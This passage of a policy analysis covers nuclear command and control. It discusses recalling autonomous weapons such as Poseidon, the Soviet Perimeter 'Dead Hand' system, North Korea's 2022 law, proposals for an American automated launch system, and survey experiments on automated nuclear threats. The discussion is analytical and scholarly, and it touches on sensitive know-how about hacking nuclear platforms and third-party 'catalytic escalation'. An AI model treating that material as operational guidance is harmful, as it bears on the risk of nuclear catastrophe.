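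It could also surface to receive satellite signals and even reply. According to a paper from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, an underwater drone that surfaces to transmit is more likely to be detected. Listening without replying is safer, but then the leaders would not know whether the recall had arrived.

Sound carries much further than radio under water. Low-frequency sound can travel from the Denmark Strait to New York in some conditions, and at about 1,500 metres per second a signal would take about an hour. But the torpedo's own noise at high speed would probably drown out a faint signal. Russia would also need powerful underwater transmitters, which an enemy could destroy or jam.

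A recall would still be possible if the torpedo slowed down and rose at set times to listen. If it did so for ten minutes every six hours, it would listen six times on the way from the Denmark Strait and lose about an hour. The last time would be about five hours before it arrived. Russia's leaders could then call off the attack for most of the voyage, but each rise would give submarine hunters a chance to find the torpedo. Scheduling the last one later would shorten the final period without contact but bring the torpedo up in the most heavily patrolled water.

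Burevestnik would be easier to contact, because radio works well in air. Russia could in principle send it a recall by satellite at almost any time during a flight as long as the 15-hour test the Arms Control Association reported. A recalled Burevestnik would still have to come down with its reactor, so ditching it in the ocean would prevent a nuclear explosion but might contaminate the sea.

### Rules for when contact is lost

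Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does if it hears nothing. Silence could mean that the leaders are dead, that the enemy is jamming the link, or simply that the receiver is broken, and the weapon may have no way to tell these apart. There are five obvious rules:

| If contact fails, the weapon... | Effect on deterrence | Effect on accidents | Effect of enemy jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
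| continues to its target | Strongest, because retaliation needs no further messages | Most dangerous, because a recall may never arrive | Prevents a recall, so the attack goes ahead |
| returns to base | Weak if the enemy can break the link | Prevents an attack, but brings a possibly faulty weapon into a friendly port | Sends the weapon home |
| waits at a set place | Moderate, since retaliation may come late | Gives leaders time, but leaves a live weapon unattended | Delays the attack until contact returns |
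| disarms itself for good | Weak, because one failure removes the weapon | Safest, though someone may find the warhead | Removes the weapon permanently |
| proceeds only after a fresh confirmation | Depends on leaders and the link surviving | Stops a mistaken launch if leaders notice the mistake in time | Stops the attack |

The most important choice is whether the torpedo continues by default or requires confirmation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a message has a 90% chance of reaching the torpedo after a false alarm, when the command system is intact, but only a 40% chance after a real nuclear attack. Suppose also that leaders always discover a false alarm before the torpedo arrives.

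If the torpedo continues unless it receives a recall, leaders can stop it after 90% of false alarms, and lost messages never prevent genuine retaliation. If it needs confirmation to attack, it never attacks after a false alarm, because nobody confirms the order, but it also fails to attack in 60% of real wars. A government that built the weapon because it doubted its ability to retaliate would find that failure rate very hard to accept.

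The gap between 90% and 40% rests on Frankel's argument that an accidental launch would most likely happen when there was no all-out attack and communications still worked. This makes a recall more useful than it would be if the link were equally unreliable in both cases, and makes "continue unless recalled" a better rule than it first appears, though a 10% chance of destroying a city by mistake is still terrible.

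A government could use different rules for different launches. It could require a fresh confirmation if it launched on a warning that might be false, and drop the requirement once nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Frankel's disable code is similar in that leaders can give up the option to abort when they no longer want it. But leaders who expected to die within minutes might drop the confirmation requirement immediately.

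The two rules also give the enemy different incentives. The Americans would have a reason to spare the Russian leaders and transmitters that control Poseidon if they believed it would continue unless recalled, but a reason to destroy them if they believed it needed confirmation to attack. The confirmation rule is safer in a false alarm but may encourage a decapitation strike in a war. The Americans would probably not know which rule Russia had chosen, and Russia could lie about it.

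Lemmer lists as an open question whether Russia can recall Poseidon. There are a few hints that Russia cannot. Leonkov told Lenta.ru that nobody can cancel its strike, but he was praising the weapon and did not describe its design. Horowitz and colleagues cite the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton, who expects Poseidon's operating modes and route to be simple and therefore reliable.

Lydia Wachs, writing in *The 2021 UK PONI Papers* (Alecsandru, 2021), studied Russian military articles about AI. She found that the writers value autonomous navigation partly because it protects uncrewed systems from interference with their communications. They generally support keeping humans in control but do not explain how much control people should have. For a torpedo, these aims conflict because a weapon that ignores outside signals cannot obey a recall. This evidence is consistent with a torpedo that cannot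 be recalled or stopped after launch, but it is much too limited to establish this.

### Uncrewed platforms on patrol

An uncrewed bomber or submarine on patrol carries nuclear weapons before anyone has decided to attack, so it can fail with them aboard in peacetime. By contrast, a fault during a torpedo's voyage can matter only after a launch, which may never happen.

No state is known to run such patrols. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Conventional systems are developing faster. In September 2026 the Russian website SecurityLab reported that XV Excalibur, a British experimental uncrewed submarine, had released a heavy torpedo on a command from AI.

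Lemmer also asks whether Poseidon might roam the oceans for months in regular contact with Russian commanders, waiting for an order to attack. Each contact would risk revealing its position. A version that waited on the seabed could stay still and quiet, but Lemmer notes that Russia would need special ships to place and retrieve it.

A patrol platform that loses contact should return to base, since nobody has ordered an attack, but a broken platform may be unable to do so. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. Iran claimed to have taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Both explanations raise concerns about putting nuclear weapons on such an aircraft.

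Even at a low failure rate, losses add up over long patrols. Ten aircraft kept constantly in the air would fly 87,600 hours a year. If one aircraft crashed for every 100,000 flight hours, a rate chosen only for illustration, the country would lose a nuclear-armed aircraft about every 14 months.

Crewed bombers carry this risk too. The United States kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air for much of the 1960s, and several crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, including the one at Goldsboro. The crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the Air Force ended the flights after Thule. The danger came largely from keeping nuclear weapons in the air for so long, which uncrewed bombers would make easier.

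Hacking is a greater concern without a crew to shut an intruder out by hand. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an intruder might get in through infected maintenance software as well as the radio link, so a platform with no radio could still be vulnerable. A nuclear bomber that suddenly flew towards another country would cause alarm even with its weapons locked.

The intruder might work for neither side in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a third party hacking one state's weapons and using them to attack another, so that the two fight each other. They consider it one of the less likely dangers. The hacker would have to defeat several protections and leave no obvious trace, and the victim would have to retaliate before investigating. But defenders should take it seriously, because a small state or a terrorist group has no other easy way to start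 a nuclear war between great powers.

An uncrewed weapon can also reach the wrong place without any interference. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so a submerged vehicle has to estimate its position from its own movements, perhaps with help from a map of the seabed. Aircraft navigation systems of this kind can drift by about one nautical mile an hour. A torpedo with similar equipment and no corrections could be 57 nautical miles off course after a voyage from Bear Island to New York, far enough to miss the city. If the target were near a border, the torpedo could reach another country's port. The best naval systems drift far less, so money and good engineering can mostly solve this problem.

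Software that chose its own targets would add the risk of misidentification, even if the weapon navigated perfectly.

### Whether long patrols buy time

The best argument for uncrewed patrols is that they might calm a crisis, since a government with bombers already in the air can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Horowitz and colleagues add that long-endurance drones could stay near a trouble spot longer than crewed aircraft, which would give leaders another way to signal resolve.

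The extra time is an advantage for a state with few weapons and vulnerable airbases, but leaders can use it only while they can communicate with the drones. If the drones return home when they lose contact, an enemy could begin an attack by jamming them and then strike the bases where they land. An insecure government would be tempted to program them to continue their mission instead, in which case jamming could start a nuclear war.

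The value of a launch as a signal depends on whether the enemy can detect the platform. Radar can detect a large drone, but a submarine is designed to stay hidden, so its departure signals nothing unless its owner announces it. Crewed bombers already provide such signals, so uncrewed aircraft would mainly add endurance, which is useful in a crisis that lasts for weeks.

A drone patrol close to the enemy reassures its owner but could make the other side more afraid of a surprise attack. A drone flying at 900 kilometres an hour could reach a target 1,000 kilometres away in little more than an hour, and any missile it carried might arrive sooner.

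An enemy may also be quicker to shoot at an aircraft with nobody on board. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew helped prevent a wider conflict. But if the drone had been part of a small nuclear force, its owner would have lost some of its ability to retaliate and might have feared losing the rest.

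Launching a Poseidon torpedo would be a much riskier signal than sending out a bomber. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Russia would use a very large warhead on land in a limited nuclear war, since this would invite an equally severe response. Russia could still send a torpedo to sea and offer to recall it in return for concessions, but the Americans would have to believe that it was coming and that Russia could stop it. If they doubted that Russia could recall it, they would have little reason to make concessions and a strong reason to attack the remaining Poseidon submarines.

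## Systems for retaliating after the leaders are dead

Recalling a weapon or launching one in retaliation requires a living person with the authority to order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case an American strike killed everyone who could order retaliation. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s.

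### How Perimeter works

The best-known description is by the journalist Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired magazine. One of his main sources was Valery Yarynich, the former missile officer who also described Russia's launch procedure. In Thompson's account, the system works in six steps:

1. Activation: a senior official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
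2. Detection: the system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. Contact: if the sensors indicate an explosion, it checks whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still works.
4. Waiting: if a link works and there are no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone with authority is presumably alive to decide.
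5. Transfer: if the links are dead, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. Launch: the officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, the rockets broadcast launch orders to whatever nuclear missiles have survived.

According to Hoffman, the officers are in a buried concrete globe and check three conditions: the leadership must have given permission in advance, contact with it must have failed, and nuclear weapons must have exploded.

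The rockets have to survive an attack that destroys much of the force they command. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, said their silos stood near the ICBM fields and each rocket served a particular cluster of missiles. The silos could reportedly withstand more than 200 times normal air pressure, over twice the figure a Soviet general gave for ordinary missile silos.

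In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith describes a test on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an ICBM left its silo in Kazakhstan.

### Where the former officials disagree

The system Thompson describes has people in the bunker. Some former Soviet officials described a system that needed no people after activation, while others said the Soviet Union never built one. Most of this testimony comes from interviews for a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which the National Security Archive published in 2009.

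| Official | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin (December 1992) | Senior staff officer responsible for the missile force's control systems | It exists but stays off until a crisis. After that, nobody needs to push a button. |
| Vitalii Kataev (June 1993) | Central Committee adviser on strategic weapons | Leaders unblock it in an emergency, and sensors then launch the command rockets. |
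| Andrian Danilevich (December 1992) | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered full automation and rejected it as too dangerous. |
| Viktor Surikov (September 1993) | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | His team designed it and his superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev turned it down. |

The two witnesses for an automatic trigger were not independent. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Six months later, Kataev gave his own account. Hines and colleagues generally tried to question people separately to avoid this problem.

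The testimony against an automatic trigger is also inconsistent. Surikov said that Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. If so, Korobushin later described a system he had helped to stop as operational. Hines inferred that the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff, but Kataev said that the command rockets were working by the early 1980s. The two men may have been talking about different versions of the system.

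Danilevich at first described a rocket that launched after seismic sensors detected a massive strike, and said that the Americans had built the same thing earlier. When Hines pointed out that a person had to launch the American rockets, Danilevich agreed, but it is unclear whether he meant the Soviet ones too. Later in the interview he said that full automation could cause an accidental nuclear war and that the idea was not developed further.

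Hines concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), that the Soviet Union very probably deployed command rockets by the mid-to-late 1970s. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype, but he could not establish that it ever entered service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) also leaves open whether the trigger entered service, but cites two specialists, Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, who believe it did.

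Hoffman's version reconciles most of the testimony. According to him, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, dropped it, and built one with duty officers. This fits Surikov's rejected design and Danilevich's worries about automation. It also fits what Korobushin and Kataev said about activation and sensors, though not their claim that no person was needed afterwards. They may have left out the bunker crew because its job was to follow instructions. Perimeter was therefore most likely semi-automatic, but the evidence consists of the memories of a few men, some of whom had worked on the system and were proud of it.

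### Perimeter today

In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published reports on an underground command post at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, procurement records showed large deliveries of building materials to the site, known as Object 1335, between 2018 and 2024. Jeffrey Lewis, who with Tertrais wrote the comparison of nuclear-armed states, told reporters that the control system for Perimeter was there. A Norwegian military academic suggested that Russia was protecting the site against bunker-busting bombs like those the United States had used in Iran.

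*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) argues that Russia never switched off the Dead Hand, despite some headlines announcing its reactivation. Podvig accepts that the site has had a major upgrade, but sees no sign that this changed how Russia commands its nuclear forces. Podvig, who runs a research project on those forces, uses "Dead Hand" to describe a general approach more than a single machine. He argues that since the early 1970s, Moscow has mainly planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Once early-warning sensors detect an attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command", an enabling step that does not itself launch anything.

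Records of building work are good evidence that Russia invested in the bunker, but weak evidence about automation, since a site with a human crew and one run by software would both need construction. BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026) notes that the investigation could not confirm what some parts of the site were for. Nobody outside the Russian system seems to know whether the duty officers still have to act, or whether newer software does some of the checking.

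### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

The Soviets kept Perimeter well hidden, which seems pointless for a deterrent, because a system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about Perimeter in 2009, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

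*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's three explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Officials were secretive about everything, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had also built it "to deter themselves". Thompson reports that after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning would be under enormous pressure to launch before they died. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the warning was false. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if they were dead. Yarynich told Thompson that the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake".

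A simple model shows why this could work. Suppose leaders think that a warning has probability *p* of being real, and that if they wait, there is a probability *q* that their forces will still retaliate. Suppose also that they consider failing to retaliate exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. They should then launch at once only if:

p × (1 − q) > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (2 − q)

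If waiting leaves only a 10% chance of retaliation, leaders should launch when they are more than 53% sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, they should launch only if they are more than 91% sure. Most false alarms would leave them much less sure than that.

The model assumes that Perimeter makes retaliation likely, but Perimeter cannot protect the missiles that receive its orders. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the missile force's science and technology committee, calculated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The force's own research institute estimated 10%. Danilevich thought that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage, and Kalashnikov's figure was far below that. Kalashnikov told Hines in 1993 that later improvements to the command system had not solved the problem.

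Soviet forces also kept the option of launching early. Korobushin said that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds and that the force was preparing only to launch before the American warheads landed. This contradicts Podvig's view that the main plan was to absorb the attack before retaliating. If Korobushin was right, Perimeter gave leaders a reason to wait, but the rest of the system was still designed to launch quickly.

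Switching Perimeter on also creates a danger that something other than an attack will trigger it. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could do so, Korobushin replied that the system was not on. That is reassuring in peacetime, but the system would be on in a crisis, when misunderstandings and broken communications are most likely. RAND researchers include a false indication of attack by Dead Hand among their scenarios for a nuclear launch. This is much less likely than a simple radar error because the system requires both an explosion and lost contact, but a single event, such as a limited strike on Moscow's communications or an accidental nuclear explosion near them, might produce both.

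The response would then be far out of proportion. According to Korobushin, the system would launch every remaining missile, and Kataev said the plan assumed economic targets. Yet when Hines asked Kataev how the Politburo would have responded to two or three nuclear explosions in Siberia, he said after a long pause that he did not know. Living leaders could have responded with a smaller strike or tried to negotiate.

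The argument for self-restraint holds only if enough missiles survive and leaders trust the system. It does not explain why the Soviets kept the system secret. The system could still have reassured Soviet leaders if they had told the Americans about it, and telling them would have made a decapitation strike look less attractive. Habit and the fear of sabotage are better explanations for the secrecy.

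### North Korea's law of September 2022

North Korea, by contrast, published its threat. On 8 September 2022 its parliament passed a law on its nuclear forces. If an enemy attack puts the command system for those forces "in danger", the law requires North Korea to respond "automatically and immediately" with a nuclear strike on the attackers, their command and the place the attack came from. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". We Are The Mighty, an American military news site, reproduces this wording in English.

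The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as a response to decapitation strikes, which South Korean and American forces have simulated in exercises. The clause was new in 2022, but Kim Jong Un already had sole authority over nuclear weapons.

"Automatically" is the least clear word in the law. It could refer to a machine, or it could equally mean that officers must carry out a prepared plan without waiting for a new order. The second reading amounts to pre-delegation, which requires only sealed written orders and no special technology. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built sensors and command rockets like those of Perimeter. Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* raises the possibility that Kim would delegate launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis, but that would be hard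 to reconcile with the rest of the law, which leaves every decision to him.

It is also unclear who would judge that the command system was "in danger". The attack need not be nuclear, and Kim need not be dead or out of contact. On a literal reading, a conventional missile strike on a communications bunker would be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack would be too. Perimeter's conditions, as Thompson reports them, are much stricter. The law separately lists conditions for nuclear use. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, one of them covers a non-nuclear strike on the leadership that is only "imminent".

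The vagueness may be deliberate, since an enemy that does not know where the threshold is may stay further away from it. But a North Korean officer has to interpret the same words, possibly within minutes and without working telephone lines. *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy specialists, warns that the clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. The risk is greatest if North Korean commanders take "immediately" literally, because they would then have no time for a waiting period like Perimeter's.

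### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States build its own automated system. They argued that the country had designed its command system for an era when Soviet missiles would be launched from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were now shortening that time, a process they called "attack-time compression". They warned that the president might not be able to make and transmit a decision before the warheads arrived. The AI-based system they proposed would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

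Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They ask whether the present system would let a president decide on retaliation in time after sensors detected a launch or a nuclear weapon exploded, and answer, "We do not know."

Perimeter addresses the main danger after a nuclear explosion, which is that the president is dead or cut off. After a launch warning, the president is alive but short of time. A machine that solved the shortage of time would have to retaliate before anyone could be certain the attack was real, so it would be more dangerous than Perimeter, which waits for explosions on its own country's territory.

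The speed of newer weapons is also a weaker argument for automation than it seems. Ordinary ICBM warheads already travel at hypersonic speeds. Gliding weapons are hard to track mainly because they fly lower, so ground radars detect them later. Cruise missiles are slow, and the worry is that they will go undetected. Automation would not help against a missile the sensors missed, and if the sensors picked up something ambiguous, the software would have the same poor data as the president.

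Field's *Strangelove redux* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2019) described the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button and noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, Perimeter. The comparison alone does not refute the proposal, since Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union safer in some crises. Horowitz and colleagues raised a more serious objection, which is the lack of real attack data for training such a system.

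The United States also has less need for such a system than most countries. Its missile submarines at sea would survive even if the president took hours to decide, so a shorter warning time mainly threatens the ICBMs and the bombers on the ground. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a submarine is useless without an order. That is a good reason to make sure someone survives to give one and can transmit it, but it does not require software to make the decision.

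### Ways to keep people in charge

Pre-delegation is the oldest alternative. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. A commander can notice that a report makes no sense, or that the war has stopped. But pre-delegation still increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war.

A semi-automatic Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation in which machinery checks the conditions before officers receive any authority. In one respect this is safer than trusting a general's judgement, because a general could act without an explosion or a break in contact. Leaders could combine the two by giving authority to a senior commander only after the same checks, and leaving the commander free to refuse. The Soviet duty officers may have had much less freedom to refuse.

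In Britain, each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters stay locked in safes aboard, and a commander opens one only after concluding that such an attack has happened. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

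The prime minister's letters have two advantages over a dead hand. They can order restraint, and the enemy cannot know whether they do. They also allow time, because a hidden submarine can spend days checking whether Britain still exists. British submarines have no coded locks, so no surviving official has to send a code. However, the prime minister has to decide without knowing who attacked or why. The arrangement also depends on submarines staying hidden, so it would suit North Korea poorly.

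Airborne command posts are meant to keep a decision-maker alive instead. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had at least one such aircraft in the air, with a general on board and the equipment to take over if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. An attacker could not reliably hit a moving aircraft with a missile aimed at a fixed point. But the aircraft needed fuel and a way to communicate with the forces, and the general could act lawfully only on a surviving leader's order or on authority given in advance.

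More durable communications, such as relay aircraft and spare satellites, would improve all of these arrangements, including the ordinary one in which a living president gives the order. They would also help leaders cancel an order or agree to a ceasefire. A command rocket cannot help with either once it has broadcast its message.

Command rockets do not need an automatic trigger. The United States kept its own version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, on Minuteman missiles until 1991. It could broadcast launch orders after an attack had destroyed other communication links, but a person had to launch it.

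## Automated launch as a means of coercion

A state could also automate its launch decision to win a confrontation that it started. Perimeter was defensive, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a country could invade its neighbour and then announce that its computers would launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervened.

Coercion means getting one's way by threatening harm. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or give something up. Compellence is usually harder, partly because the target has to give in visibly. The invader's threat has elements of both, since it would deter other countries from intervening and compel them to abandon an ally they had promised to defend.

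### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

When both sides can retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the target may assume the threat is a bluff. Charles de Gaulle doubted American promises to defend France for this reason, asking whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Threats are easier to believe when a country is defending its own survival, because it then has less to lose by carrying them out.

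The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little historical evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics often point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Other scholars think nuclear threats can work, and some argue that a larger arsenal gives a country an advantage because its leaders will take bigger risks.

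The economist Schelling (1980) proposed a way around the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can do something that makes nuclear war more likely, without threatening to start one deliberately, and leave the other side to decide whether to live with the risk. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes Schelling's later comparison to two climbers roped together and arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

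In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. It works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and still has time to swerve, and the drivers crash if both throw out their wheels.

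Leaders can partly commit themselves to carrying out a threat by putting their forces on high alert, giving launch authority to subordinates, or making the threat so publicly that backing down would humiliate them. In each case, a person still has to decide to fire and may refuse. A computer would not hesitate unless someone had programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

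### The target's choice

A simple model shows what automation might change. Let *Y* be what the target would lose by yielding, *N* what it would lose in a nuclear attack, and *p* the probability of a nuclear attack if it resists. Assume for now that yielding removes the danger completely. Resisting then costs *p* × *N* on average and yielding costs *Y*, so the target should back down when:

p > Y / N

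Suppose an enemy threatens a nuclear attack if a government intervenes to defend an ally. The government rates the harm of abandoning the ally at 10 and the harm of a nuclear attack at 100, so it should yield if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If it thinks there is only a 4% chance that the enemy's leader would carry out the threat, the expected harm of intervening is 4, and it should intervene. Now suppose the enemy hands the decision to a computer that would detect an intervention and launch 90% of the time. The expected harm of intervening rises to 90, so the government should yield, even though the enemy has no more weapons than before and its leader is no more willing to use them.

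The threshold rises with the target's loss from yielding. If the enemy demanded the target's own capital, that loss might be 50, and the target should then resist unless it thought an attack was more likely than not. A government that expected one concession to lead to further demands would also count yielding as a larger loss.

Accidents weaken the threat in a less obvious way. If the computer might launch by mistake even when the target obeys, yielding leaves some risk, *a*, and the condition becomes:

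p − a > Y / N

The target should compare the danger of resisting with the danger of obeying. A machine certain to launch regardless of what the target did would be terrifying but would give the target no reason to yield.

### Three survey experiments

No government is known to have made a threat of this kind, so there are no historical cases to study. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea with three surveys in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance.

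The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ended. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it has made nuclear threats before and, unlike several other nuclear powers, has not pledged to keep humans in control.

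Participants read one of two versions of the threat. In one, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, he has announced that Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order, and the automated version adds that the system is on.

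Two of the surveys sampled the public and the third sampled members of Parliament (MPs). The MPs read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat that Putin controlled. Some figures for MPs come from an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
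| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

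In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Overall support for crossing it was between 42% and 47%, despite the threat to Britain itself. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many people took the promise to Estonia seriously or thought Putin was bluffing.

The automated version in Study 1 had stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this might exaggerate the contrast, since a real system might include an override, so they removed the sentence for Study 2, along with its counterpart in the other version. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. They also seemed somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Study 2 had more participants than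 Study 1, so sample size alone probably doesn't explain the weaker result. The threat's effect on willingness to cross the line seems to depend partly on telling people that nobody can intervene.

The MPs thought nuclear use was about 39% likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the red line when a computer was in charge. If automation works by making the threat more believable, as the theory holds, they should have rated nuclear use as more likely in the computer version.

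Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, which is unfamiliar and can't be bargained with, and so chosen to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down before an unprecedented machine than before a familiar kind of threat. In the model, the second explanation lowers *Y*, the loss from yielding, and doesn't change *p*. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey results can't be used to distinguish between them.

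The public's answers don't fit the simple model well either. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not. The extra danger from crossing the line, *p* − *a*, therefore hardly changed. If people reasoned as the model assumes, automation gave them no more reason to yield unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO agreed to stay out, and the threat included no such promise. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents might encourage the target to back down, but that works only if backing down ends the risk.

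People probably didn't make this calculation. They may have found a nuclear-armed computer frightening and wanted to keep away from it. *Out of the Loop* reports that the higher perceived chance of nuclear use explains a little over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition to crossing the line in Study 1. Dread, or other reasons that the survey did not measure, could explain the rest.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to make Russia look more menacing and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat shifts opinion about as far as it will go. *Out of the Loop* does find such effects when it compares explicit threats with a vague warning that all participants read first. Leaders usually prefer vague threats, so a government that switched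 from a vague threat to an automated one might still provoke its enemies to rearm.

### Limits of the experiments

The most important limit is that Schwartz and Horowitz removed all doubt about whether the system was real. They did this to compare two strong threats, and they say that uncertainty could make an automated threat less effective. The surveys therefore estimate what automation might achieve once an enemy believes the system is real, but not how hard it would be to convince an enemy of that.

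The two versions differed in more than who decides. In the automated one, Putin makes a second public announcement and the trigger is described more precisely. A second announcement commits a leader more strongly to the threat, so part of the effect might come from that commitment.

The MPs could see exactly what had changed between the versions, which might have encouraged some of them to change their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research that found little distortion from this kind of design, and MPs who wanted to look consistent would tend to give the same answer twice, which would hide an effect. The design is reasonable with so few participants. But a shift of 9 percentage points among 117 people is a net change of about ten MPs. If automation made no real difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in fifty, and testing several outcomes makes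 such a chance result more likely.

The size of the effect also depends on the measure. On a seven-point scale, the MPs' answers shifted by 0.56 points between the vague warning and the automated threat. Most of that shift came from making the nuclear threat explicit, and only 0.18 points came from automation. The share of MPs who would cross the line fell by 13.3 percentage points, of which automation accounted for about 9.

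A survey also cannot reproduce a crisis. The participants had no intelligence briefings, military advisers or allies to consult. Few of the MPs would take part in a British government's decision, and their survey answers might differ from how they would vote if Russian troops were in Estonia. Public opinion still matters because it affects how much backing down would hurt a government.

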